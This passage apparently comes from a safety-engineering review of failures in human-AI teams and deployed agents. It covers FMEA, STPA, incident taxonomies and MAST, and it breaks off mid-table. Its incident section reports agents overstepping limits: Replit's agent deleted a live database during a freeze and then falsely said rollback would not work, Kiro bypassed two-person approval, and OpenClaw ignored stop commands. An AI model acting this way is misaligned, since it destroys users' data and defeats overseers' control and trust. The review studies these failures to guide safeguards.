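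The method is also less developed for information that passes from a person to the AI. The worked example has one row for this direction, and its failure modes are blank. Larwood and colleagues call the table a subset, so they may have left out work that they had done. They do describe misuse and disuse as human-to-machine failures, but those terms describe how controllers treat the AI's advice and not what they tell it. Possible entries for the blank row include:

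- The controller chooses a different sequence but does not enter it, so the AI keeps planning around the old one.
- The controller enters the wrong call sign.
- The AI misinterprets a correct instruction.

A diagram may also lack an arrow it should have. If controllers cannot tell the AI that a particular aircraft must land first, the analyst has no interaction point to examine. Couch and Miller list missing controls among the threats to the human role in such teams, along with too little time and poorly calibrated trust.

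In *Towards a Meta-Model to Specify and Design Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider, Miller and McGuirl (2019) offer a way to look for missing arrows. They start from what the team has to achieve. For an imaginary reconnaissance flight with unreliable GPS, they listed 23 responsibilities and the 27 capabilities that two people and three artificial agents would need to fulfil them. They tested this model against written scenarios and found missing interfaces between a person and an artificial agent. One resulting requirement was that the pilot should be able to constrain the autopilot's plan to avoid threats and bad weather. Analysts could make a similar check before drawing the activity diagram for Larwood and colleagues' method.

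The last step, failure tracing, has no fixed procedure because, as Larwood and colleagues explain, the analysis depends on the system. They compare it to eigenvalue analysis, a mathematical technique that can show whether a disturbance grows or dies away. Suppose a one-minute change in an arrival estimate moves the recommended landing time by three minutes, and software that assigns airport gates doubles that shift to six, so the disturbance has grown sixfold. If the gate software ignored changes under five minutes, the disturbance would stop there.

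That calculation works for delays, but a confusing recommendation has no obvious number to multiply. Analysts could also stop tracing the effects at different points, one when the controller ignores the AI and another when an aircraft runs low on fuel. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) deals with such cascades across a system's life cycle.

Larwood and colleagues report no trial in which other analysts used their method. In their example, they apply it to a system they invented, which is weak evidence that it would find failures HAZOP or STPA would miss. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) instead builds its categories from incidents.

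### Experiments on reliance

An experiment with nurses provides evidence of what the human side of such a method needs to cover. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes the study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Nurses assessed patients with and without AI predictions, and the researchers measured how well the nurses' level of concern distinguished emergencies from other cases.

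Nurses performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% on this measure would presumably mean that nurses no longer distinguished the two groups, and a larger fall would mean that they were more concerned about the wrong patients. These figures describe the extremes, so they do not show whether the AI would help or harm on average.

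Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. A team therefore shouldn't assume that extra information on the screen will prevent over-reliance.

Nurses handled many of the damaging cases easily without AI. According to AI Frontiers, the nurses did not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they were making too little effort or consciously leaving the decision to the AI. This is a problem for the human intent lens, because the nurses presumably meant to use the predictions as the designers intended, as one source of information. An analyst who asked only about their intentions would record "use" and miss the failure.

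The analyst could avoid this by recording what the operator does and whether the advice is right:

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Appropriate rejection |

The table also shows a weakness in monitoring how often operators accept recommendations. Suppose the landing system is right 90 times in 100. One controller rejects exactly the 10 bad sequences, while another rejects 10 at random, which on average means rejecting 9 good sequences (disuse) and accepting 9 bad ones (misuse). Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, so the airport could tell them apart only by finding out afterwards which recommendations were right.

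Relying too little on AI can also worsen results. Nurses who ignored the most correct predictions would have missed an improvement of more than 50%. An article in *INSIGHT* (2026), the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), cites a 2023 study in which AI alone detected fake reviews better than people did, with or without AI. In the same study, people working with AI were best at identifying birds. Whether a person should overrule the AI therefore depends on the task.

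The article reports a simulation, with no human participants, of 21 ways to divide work between people and AI. In the simulation, a vehicle had to cross a minefield, and a person, an AI system or both judged whether each road was clear. The researchers ran each test environment 5,000 times. To represent fatigue, they made the simulated person slightly less accurate after every decision, and slightly more likely to accept the AI's judgement or hand decisions over to it.

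In the arrangement most like the landing system, the AI judged each road first. The person approved the result if the AI's confidence was high enough and otherwise made a new judgement. Both this arrangement and leaving every judgement to the person became riskier as the maps grew and the person tired, while the risk with AI alone stayed steady. The approval arrangement was also among the most sensitive to a change of terrain. Having the person judge first and consulting the AI only in doubtful cases gave much more consistent results across terrains, though it was not always the fastest or safest choice.

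The effect of fatigue follows partly from the researchers' assumptions, so the simulation can't show how quickly real operators would tire. The researchers also assumed that the person and the AI both had perfectly calibrated confidence. The nurses' difficulty in recognising wrong predictions suggests that this assumption is optimistic, and that real approvers could do worse. For the landing system, an analyst would need to record whether controllers form their own plan before they see the recommendation, and to estimate the likelihood of misuse separately for the start and end of a shift.

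## Classifying what went wrong between people and deployed AI agents

Larwood and colleagues start from a design and ask how each exchange between a person and an AI component could fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from failures that had already happened. It sorts 695 incidents into 12 failure modes and compares how each mode appeared at low and high levels of AI autonomy.

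Wang and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that takes in information, reasons about it with some autonomy and acts towards goals set by its user. This covers software that deletes files and spends money, but also chatbots, voice assistants and an image editor. They needed a definition this wide because they wanted low-autonomy cases for comparison. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, are stricter. They tell editors to label a system an agent only if there is evidence that it carried out several consequential steps, such as changing accounts or sending messages.

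### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

The records came from two public collections of reported AI failures and controversies, as they stood on 17 June 2026. The AIAAIC Repository (its initials stand for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") supplied 2,249 and the AI Incident Database 1,505. The team searched them in three ways:

- They checked more than 400 product names from AIAAIC's records by hand, and retrieved the incidents involving the 98 products that met their definition of an agent.
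- They added incidents that the collections had tagged "agentic".
- They searched the titles for "agent" and "bot".

The search produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. The researchers then read the news reports behind each record and excluded another 255. They excluded 135 because no real agent was involved, 52 because there was no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, as in disputes over training data. A later check of records outside the search results found some missed incidents but no new kind of failure.

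### Three stages and 12 modes

The team took its overall structure from *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which condenses 168 design recommendations into 18 guidelines and groups them by when they apply: "initially", "during interaction", "when wrong" and "over time". For example, designers should make clear at the start what a system can do, and make its mistakes easy to correct.

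Wang and colleagues merged "initially" into "during interaction" because users can still be unsure what an agent is or what it can do halfway through a task. Amershi and colleagues had earlier discarded "establish that the bot is not human" as too specific to one kind of AI, and had folded falling back to a human into another guideline because they found few examples of it. The 2026 study has a failure mode for each of these ideas, with 88 and 42 incidents respectively.

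To find the modes, two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents and grouped similar descriptions. The team then revised these groups over more than 16 rounds. They split a group if the actions open to people differed between its incidents, so "no timely intervention", where nobody has time to stop the agent, is separate from "intervention or handoff failure", where somebody tries and fails. They merged groups that described the same breakdown from different positions.

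The two researchers coded a sample of the incidents, agreed closely, and then coded them all. They rated the agent's autonomy as low if the user took part in each of its contributions, and high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. The percentages in the table are shares of the incidents at each autonomy level.

| Stage | Failure mode | Meaning | All 695 | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
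|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from, whether the AI generated it or whether a person checked it | 224 | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 38 | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
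| During interaction | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task | 261 | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
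| When wrong | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone recognises the problem, but trying to stop the agent or transfer the task to a person does not restore human control | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| When wrong | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
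| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | With repeated use, the agent's behaviour moves away from its intended role or from what the user wants | 56 | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that a user gave for one purpose gradually extends to others | 44 | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for emotional support, judgement or tasks they used to manage themselves | 54 | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

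An incident can have several modes, so the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident.

Pai's objection to the Microsoft taxonomy partly applies here, because the list mixes events with design weaknesses. A boundary violation is something an agent does, while insufficient control is a gap in what the user can do and may cause no harm until the agent misbehaves. Listing both in an FMEA table risks the same double counting.

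### The same mode at low and high autonomy

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. Wang and colleagues give examples of each, including these:

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | A German man's Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and police entered his home to unplug it. | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. |
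| Boundary violation | A student asked Playground AI to make her portrait look more professional. It lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. | A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31. |
| No timely intervention | Apple Intelligence sent out a notification that a darts player had won a championship before the final had taken place. | A deceptive request led a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records. It did not have to wait for anyone's approval. |
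| No effective repair | Microsoft Copilot falsely portrayed a journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The claims reappeared three days after their removal. | Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files. The command bypassed the recycle bin. |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private. | Amazon's Kiro agent used an engineer's elevated permissions to change a live system without the usual second approval. |

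When an agent has little autonomy, the failure is usually a wrong or unwanted output, which a person may still be able to reject. A highly autonomous agent has often already changed a file or an account, or affected other people, by the time the user finds out, and it can do more before anyone checks the longer it works alone.

Agents can also harm people who have never used them. In one case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore their place when its user asked it to. The removed member had no way to see the agent's plan or stop it, so a safety argument that relies on "the user" noticing a problem would not cover them.

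### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

Wang and colleagues classify this as insufficient control because Lemkin had no way to make the freeze binding. They argue that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, because an agent weighs it against its other instructions. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This is a stronger barrier because an agent with access only to a development copy can't delete live data, even if it ignores every instruction.

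In a second failure during the incident, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account.

If he had accepted the answer, he might have abandoned data he could still recover. An assurance case that depends on operators restoring lost data should therefore explain how they will know what they can restore, since the agent that deleted the data is a poor source for this.

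### The Kiro outage

The second case occurred in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to The Standard, which summarises a *Financial Times* investigation, engineers let the company's Kiro coding tool change a system used by customers. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

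Amazon disputes the newspaper's account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It calls the event extremely limited because it affected only a service for tracking cloud costs in one of the company's 39 regions, and says no customers enquired about it. Amazon also denies that a second event affected AWS, but Wang and colleagues describe the outage as at least the second such disruption within months.

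The two sides disagree about the cause more than about what happened. A misconfigured role can explain how Kiro got too much access, and the safeguard failed when the change went through without a second approval. Wang and colleagues emphasise that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as the engineer's permissions. The engineer's standing allowed the change, although the engineer was no longer deciding what to do.

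Amazon is probably right that a person with the same access could have caused the outage. The agent is still relevant, because someone who would never delete the environment might give their access to an agent that does. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. Engineers could also give an agent its own, narrower permissions, which would help whichever account of the outage is correct.

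Fortune (2026) describes a later dispute at Amazon. Internal documents for a meeting about a series of outages originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Two researchers who each had a different version of such a document could easily classify the same incident differently.

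### What the counts can show

"No timely intervention" has the largest relative difference between the two autonomy levels. It appears in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). "Boundary violation" appears in about 38% of incidents at each level.

Because their figures describe public reports and not how often agents fail in use, Wang and colleagues don't conclude that autonomy makes timely intervention much harder but has no effect on whether agents exceed their instructions. Suppose that 100 high-autonomy and 100 low-autonomy failures left no time to intervene, and that journalists reported 54 of the first group and 6 of the second. These counts would match the study's even though the two kinds of failure were equally common. Like the counts in MIT's incident tracker, the study's counts can't be used to calculate failure rates.

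The team warns that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. Companies also catch some failures before anyone outside hears about them. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent, so comparing incidents by autonomy partly means comparing old products with new ones.

Part of the difference probably also comes from the definitions. A user can usually check a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, so the case is unlikely to count as "no timely intervention". An agent that acts by itself creates many more occasions when someone could intervene too late. Wang and colleagues reasonably say that the direction of the difference fits their explanation, but this is weak confirmation because the definitions already favour a difference in that direction.

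Most of the incidents involve software, so the modes may fit less well where an agent controls a vehicle or a robot. The study also leaves out failures that occur entirely among agents.

### How configuration affects what people can do

Wang and colleagues mainly argue that how a company deploys an agent, which they call its configuration, determines what people can see, stop and undo more than the model inside it does. Configuration includes how much the agent does between points where a person is involved, whether any of those points comes before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

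A hypothetical agent that clears old files from a computer shows how this works. The model and the request are the same in each row:

| Configuration | What the user can see | Can the user stop it? | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lists files, and the user deletes them | Every file, before deletion | Yes | Yes, from the recycle bin |
| The agent deletes files after the user approves a list | Every file, before deletion | Yes, by rejecting the list | Yes, from the recycle bin |
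| The agent moves files to the recycle bin without asking | A summary afterwards | No | Yes, until someone empties the bin |
| The agent permanently deletes files without asking | A summary afterwards | No | Only from a separate backup |

If the model mistakes a folder of family photographs for clutter, the user of the first version sees a bad suggestion, but the user of the last version may lose the photographs. In a similar case, a user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

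The example also shows a limitation of using only two levels of autonomy. The study would classify the last three configurations as high autonomy, although they leave the user with very different options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that incident reports rarely contain enough detail for a finer scale.

They also found few controls between letting an agent run and switching it off. When Figma's design tool kept copying Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. An AI researcher at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It kept going, and had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

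To find such gaps before release, the team suggests going through the 12 modes at the planned level of autonomy and asking:

- What do users know about the agent's authority?
- What can they see while it runs?
- What limits can they set before it starts?
- How long do they have before an action takes effect?
- Can they undo it?
- What does the agent carry over into its next task?

The fourth question could also reveal that a recommendation takes the controller too long to understand, a problem that the six machine questions of Larwood and colleagues miss.

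The argument about configuration is plausible, but the study does not test it. Wang and colleagues propose evaluating agents by comparing the same model on the same task under two configurations, but they don't make this comparison themselves. The model matters too, since one that reliably obeyed the freeze would have left Lemkin's database alone. For assurance, configuration is useful because engineers can check it more easily than the model's behavior. They can verify that an agent has no permission to delete live data even though they can't verify that it will obey every instruction.

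### Four safeguards that can miss these failures

Wang and colleagues name four common safeguards that can miss failures of this kind.

The first is to lower the agent's autonomy. The researchers argue that this changes the form of a failure without ruling it out, because every mode occurred at both levels. However, the change can be a large improvement, since a list of the wrong eggs is better than an unwanted purchase, and a wrong suggestion is better than a deleted drive. The overlap also partly results from how the team built the taxonomy. About two-thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy, so the modes were likely to fit such cases. The researchers accept that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories.

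Another safeguard is an approval step. An agent might skip it, or the designers might not have included one for the operation that turns out to matter. The agent can also inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to be checked, as Kiro did. Even when the step works as designed, people may start to approve everything without reviewing it.

Model testing can also miss these failures because safety benchmarks often measure how a model responds to harmful instructions or attacks, and many of the incidents involved neither. The request to tidy a desktop was harmless, and the user might have caught the mistake if the agent had shown its plan. A benchmark that scores only the model's behaviour can't detect that the user had no chance to catch it.

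The last safeguard is a long record of trouble-free operation. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot regularly for months before his car drove under a lorry in 2016, killing him. During the 37 minutes of the trip that Autopilot was on, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The months without an accident had probably made him less attentive. An engineer who cites a good operating record as evidence of safety should also check whether the operators still supervise the system as closely as they did at the start.

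Wang and colleagues do not recommend abandoning any of these measures. Their incident collection can't show how often the measures work, because it includes only cases in which something went wrong.

### What incident records leave out

According to Wang and colleagues, five facts that matter for understanding these failures are missing from both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. The right-hand column describes what their absence means for an assurance engineer.

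| Missing fact | What the engineer can't tell |
|---|---|
| The agent's level of autonomy | Whether the incident is relevant to a system with a different level |
| The number of actions between the last human input and the harm | Where an extra check might have interrupted the sequence |
| Whether there was a checkpoint | Whether to add a check or repair one that failed |
| Whether anyone could undo the outcome | How severe the failure was, and whether a recovery plan would have helped |
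| Who bore the harm | Whether the people at risk had any way to see or stop the agent |

The claim is too strong for two of the five. Atherton and McGregor list harmed or nearly harmed parties among the fields that editors of the AI Incident Database fill in. That field identifies the people affected but does not show what they could have done.

The classification that CSET contributed to the same database also has a field for autonomy. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) includes it in a comparison of incident records. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describe three levels of autonomy: the system works without simultaneous human oversight, works while a person watches and can override it, or only makes suggestions that a person decides whether to follow. This scale would separate some of the cases that the 2026 study combines.

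However, few incidents have such a rating. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counts 214 incidents with CSET's classification. CSET reports nearly 300 in total and stopped adding more in June 2024, before the Replit and Kiro incidents. Two years later the database had 1,505 incidents, so the rating covers at most a fifth of them.

The Replit deletion shows why a field for reversibility would help. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent. An engineer who read only this entry might classify the case under "no effective repair" and spend money on better backups. But the news reports show that Lemkin could recover the data and that the agent had misinformed him about this, so the case needs a different repair.

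Other industries collect much more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, healthcare and industrial operations, where formal systems gather extensive data on accidents and near misses. For instance, the British investigators' report on the Boeing 787 gives the minute at which each airport unit answered the crew's request, so readers can see that correct information arrived too late. For most AI incidents, an engineer has only news reports and a short summary. Atherton and McGregor recommend about 500 characters for the summary, which leaves little room to describe a sequence of actions.

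Their rules also exclude most cases in which a safeguard worked. An event counts as a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bystander cutting the power to a dangerous robot. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, editors would usually leave the event out. By the same rule, the database would have no record of a user who rejected an agent's plan at a built-in approval step. To estimate how often such a step works, an engineer would need the operator's own logs, including rejected plans.

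## Failures that arise between components, agents and people

An engineer can list every failure mode of every part and still miss a failure of the whole system, because some accidents happen even when every part does what it should. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) gives the example of hospital monitors that each work to a high standard but can together produce more alarms than the staff can handle. Staff then respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue, and the resulting errors harm patients.

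### A ward where every part meets its specification

Suppose a nurse looks after six patients, each with four monitors that use AI to predict when the patient's condition is getting worse. The specification allows each monitor one false alarm an hour, and all 24 stay within that limit. The nurse follows the ward's rule of checking the patient after every alarm, and each check takes two minutes.

If every monitor is at its limit, false alarms take up 48 minutes of the nurse's time each hour. The nurse will therefore be busy with a false alarm about 80% of the time when a genuine one sounds.

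An FMEA could easily miss this. It would have 24 rows for false alarms, one for each monitor, and each would list the effect as an unnecessary two-minute check, which is minor. No row would include the combined delay. The analyst might even leave the rows out, since a monitor that gives one false alarm an hour has not failed.

The four steps of STPA lead to the problem from the other direction:

1. The loss is serious injury or death, and the hazard is a patient who is getting worse without treatment.
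2. In the control diagram, the nurse controls the treatment of all six patients, and the 24 monitors send their feedback to that one nurse.
3. One unsafe control action is that the nurse treats a patient too late.
4. The analyst asks why this might happen. Alarms may arrive faster than the nurse can check them, or the nurse may have learned to expect false alarms and assume that this is another one.

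In STPA, a controller's process model is its set of beliefs about what it controls. A nurse's process model, for example, can be wrong even when every monitor is working, because the nurse can't quickly tell which alarms are genuine.

The analysis leads to a requirement for the whole ward, such as no more than six false alarms an hour for each nurse. If each nurse hears all 24 monitors, each monitor could then give only one false alarm every four hours.

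A HAZOP team could find the same problem by applying the guide word "more" to the total flow of alarms. An STPA analyst is more likely to find it because the analysis starts with the nurse's decision and examines what information the nurse has. But an analyst whose diagram included only one patient and one monitor would still miss it.

### STPA applied to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case can't give high confidence that developers have found every significant risk unless they look for hazards systematically. It cites a pilot study in which two Google engineers worked part-time for five months applying STPA to the reliability of a service. According to Google, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made the judgement in hindsight, and the study was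 about general reliability, not AI.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to cases in which people lose control of a system that contains AI. They consider delays and examine how AI could weaken each part of the control loop: the controller's rules for choosing actions, its process model, the actuators that carry out its commands, the process under control, and the sensors that report back. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

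Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI component can either control or be controlled, and that layers of control loops can create risk even if every component behaves as intended. However, their framework covers only a simple loop during operation. It does not yet cover systems with several AI agents, or controllers that combine people and AI, so engineers would have to extend it before using it for most human-AI teams.

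A more recent application, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), examines frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. One constraint is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy, so the corresponding hazard is that the model can do more than its safeguards can handle.

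A company could reach that state without anything breaking. Suppose it tests a model in March, designs safeguards for the abilities it finds, and in June gives the model a tool for running programs. The safeguards still work as designed, but the company's process model is out of date. To satisfy the constraint, the company would have to retest after every change to the model or its tools.

This requirement is useful, but deriving it does not show that STPA finds more than other methods. To test that, researchers would have to give the same AI system to separate teams using STPA, FMEA and HAZOP, and compare the results.

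Engineers also use STPA for narrower AI tools. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses it for a system that helps operators understand where hydrogen is spreading, because hazards can come from interactions between subsystems as well as from unpredictable behaviour.

The weak point is the control diagram, which analysts usually draw from the design. If AI agents can exchange messages by a route the designers did not intend, the diagram will not show that route. Comparing the diagram with logs of the running system would reveal some of the missing connections.

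### The debate over systemic failures

Many safety arguments rely on an operator to step in when automation fails, and the evidence that operators can do so comes largely from experiments. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that these experiments use too few kinds of failure. The article drew 15 commentaries.

Skraaning and Jamieson object to two common definitions of "automation failure". One covers only breakdowns of the automation itself, which leaves out accidents in which automation worked as designed but received false data. The other includes any misconception that people have about automation, which makes it too broad to help explain their performance. Skraaning and Jamieson propose three categories of failure in which automation makes the operator's work harder, and a separate category for human and organisational mistakes.

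| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | A single component or function stops working properly | Ice on an instrument deprived Midwest Express Flight 490 of reliable airspeed readings |
| Systemic automation failure | Automated equipment, logic and functions interact badly | On Air Transat Flight 236, an automatic system hid the failure of a component |
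| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design of the interaction lets the operator down | Automation enters a mode that operators do not expect or cannot see |
| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People make mistakes, or an organisation prepares them badly | The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 switched off automation by accident |

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft show how a systemic failure can develop. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) describe the software involved, MCAS, which pushed the nose down whenever the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were retracted and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, the sensor gave a false reading from the start, so MCAS pushed the nose down, as programmed, once the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted.

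The pilots' instruments did not show the sensor's reading. A person who saw it would probably have realised it was wrong, since the aircraft was climbing and accelerating normally. The designers had expected pilots to deal with a fault in MCAS by following a standard checklist. But the failed sensor set off many other alarms, so the pilots were already busy working out what was wrong when MCAS began to act.

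Van Paassen and colleagues also describe a device that opens the cockpit door automatically if the cabin loses pressure. When part of another 737 MAX's fuselage came off in flight in 2024, the door slammed open and blocked a lavatory door. The device worked as designed, but nobody had foreseen that the cockpit door would block the lavatory. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that their original taxonomy should have included such failures of foresight.

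In one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez tested the complaint about experiments by reviewing 164 studies of driving automation and matching 93 failure events to the taxonomy. Hidden or unexpected modes appeared in 82 of them, and 22 involved situations where the driver had to take over, perhaps because of an elementary failure. Only two studies used systemic failures.

This supports the claim that researchers neglect systemic failures, at least in driving. Skraaning and Jamieson had suggested that almost all experiments used a sudden, unexplained loss of automation. They acknowledge that this does not hold for the driving studies, which mostly used hidden modes.

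Another commentator, Loft, acknowledges a related weakness in his own experiments and most others. Participants typically see a fixed number of failures at random times, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. Operators in aviation and defence can learn which conditions make automation unreliable, and so can anticipate failures. Experiments might therefore underestimate how well experienced operators handle failures in familiar conditions, yet provide little evidence of how they would cope with an interaction nobody has seen before.

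Chiou agrees that failures of complex systems are hard to attribute but doubts that researchers need a classification to make progress. A company might call something an "automation failure" to draw attention to the technology when the real problem was that the company had never tested the parts together. Similarly, operators may not understand their automation because they were poorly trained, or because the interface is too bad for any reasonable amount of training to be enough. Chiou suggests labels that can overlap instead of mutually exclusive categories.

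The commentaries support this suggestion. Mumaw places the crashes of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 and Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 under both systemic failure and interaction breakdown. On the Turkish flight, the automatic throttle reduced power because it had wrongly entered a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown, while the autopilot continued the approach. With two labels, an investigator could have one team examine how the systems affected each other and another examine what the pilots could see.

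### How the whole team responds

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke endorses the idea of systemic failure and also proposes studying how the whole system responds to a failure, including whether its members reorganise to overcome it. Cooke proposes this because nuclear plants and aircraft have many people and automated parts, and it is hard to separate one operator and one machine from the rest.

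The layered dynamics approach records several signals at once. In a simulated space mission, a team including mission control, astronauts, a lunar colony and a Mars rover had to handle events such as an asteroid strike on the Moon. Researchers recorded who spoke to whom, where the vehicles were, and how two participants' heart rates varied.

They then looked for significant changes in each signal's entropy, a measure of how varied it is. The entropy of the communication signal would be zero if one pair did all the talking, and highest if every pair talked equally often. A sudden change after the asteroid strike suggests that the team has reorganised, and the timing of the changes across the layers shows how the disturbance spread. But a team that stops coordinating could also produce a sudden change, so an analyst would still need to check whether the team completed its task.

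Cooke describes an experiment by Demir and colleagues that shows why the team's response matters. Three-member teams used a remotely piloted aircraft to photograph targets. One member, secretly working with the researchers, played the part of an AI teammate. In some trials, part of a display stopped giving location information. In others, the "AI" misunderstood its teammates' requests.

The two people adapted well to the faulty display by telling each other what they needed to know. They had much more trouble with the faulty teammate. Teams overcame this problem only by repeating the request until the AI complied, and many gave up and went on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants thought they must be at fault, because the AI ought to know the task better than they did.

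Operators may recover well from the information lost in the display failure, but that result would not carry over to an AI component that takes part in the conversation. Designers should also test how people respond when such a component is confidently wrong, and give them a way to do the task without it.

### MAST and failures among AI agents

Wang and colleagues' human-agent taxonomy leaves out failures that occur entirely among agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) cover these in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* with the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They studied seven frameworks in which agents built on large language models (LLMs) share a task. In one, ChatDev, agents act as the staff of a software company, such as its chief executive, engineer and reviewer.

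The researchers developed their categories from execution traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did. Six expert annotators took part. Agreement between people was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a language model that later did the labelling reached 0.77. The latest version of the study covers 1,642 traces. The shares in the table come from an earlier version with about 200 traces.

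| Category | Meaning | Some of its modes | Share of failures in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | The agents' instructions or organisation are flawed | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | 42% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Communication or coordination breaks down during the task | Not asking for clarification, drifting away from the task, acting against one's own reasoning | 37% |
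| Task verification | The agents check the result badly or not at all | Stopping too soon, wrongly confirming a result | 21% |

Cemri and colleagues list 14 modes in all and do not claim that the list is exhaustive. The percentages are shares of the failures found, not failure rates.

Failures in a multi-agent system don't by themselves show how much of the trouble comes from coordination, because an agent working alone can also repeat a step, lose track of its history or declare success too soon. Even "acting against one's own reasoning", which MAST counts as misalignment between agents, can occur inside a single one. To find out what the interactions add, an analyst would have to give the same tasks to one agent and to several.

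*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the categories to decide where to put checks. It links them to the specifications each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. This helps because one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake not checked at the handoff can spread through the whole chain.

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to newer models by labelling 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems.

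| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Failure modes per failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
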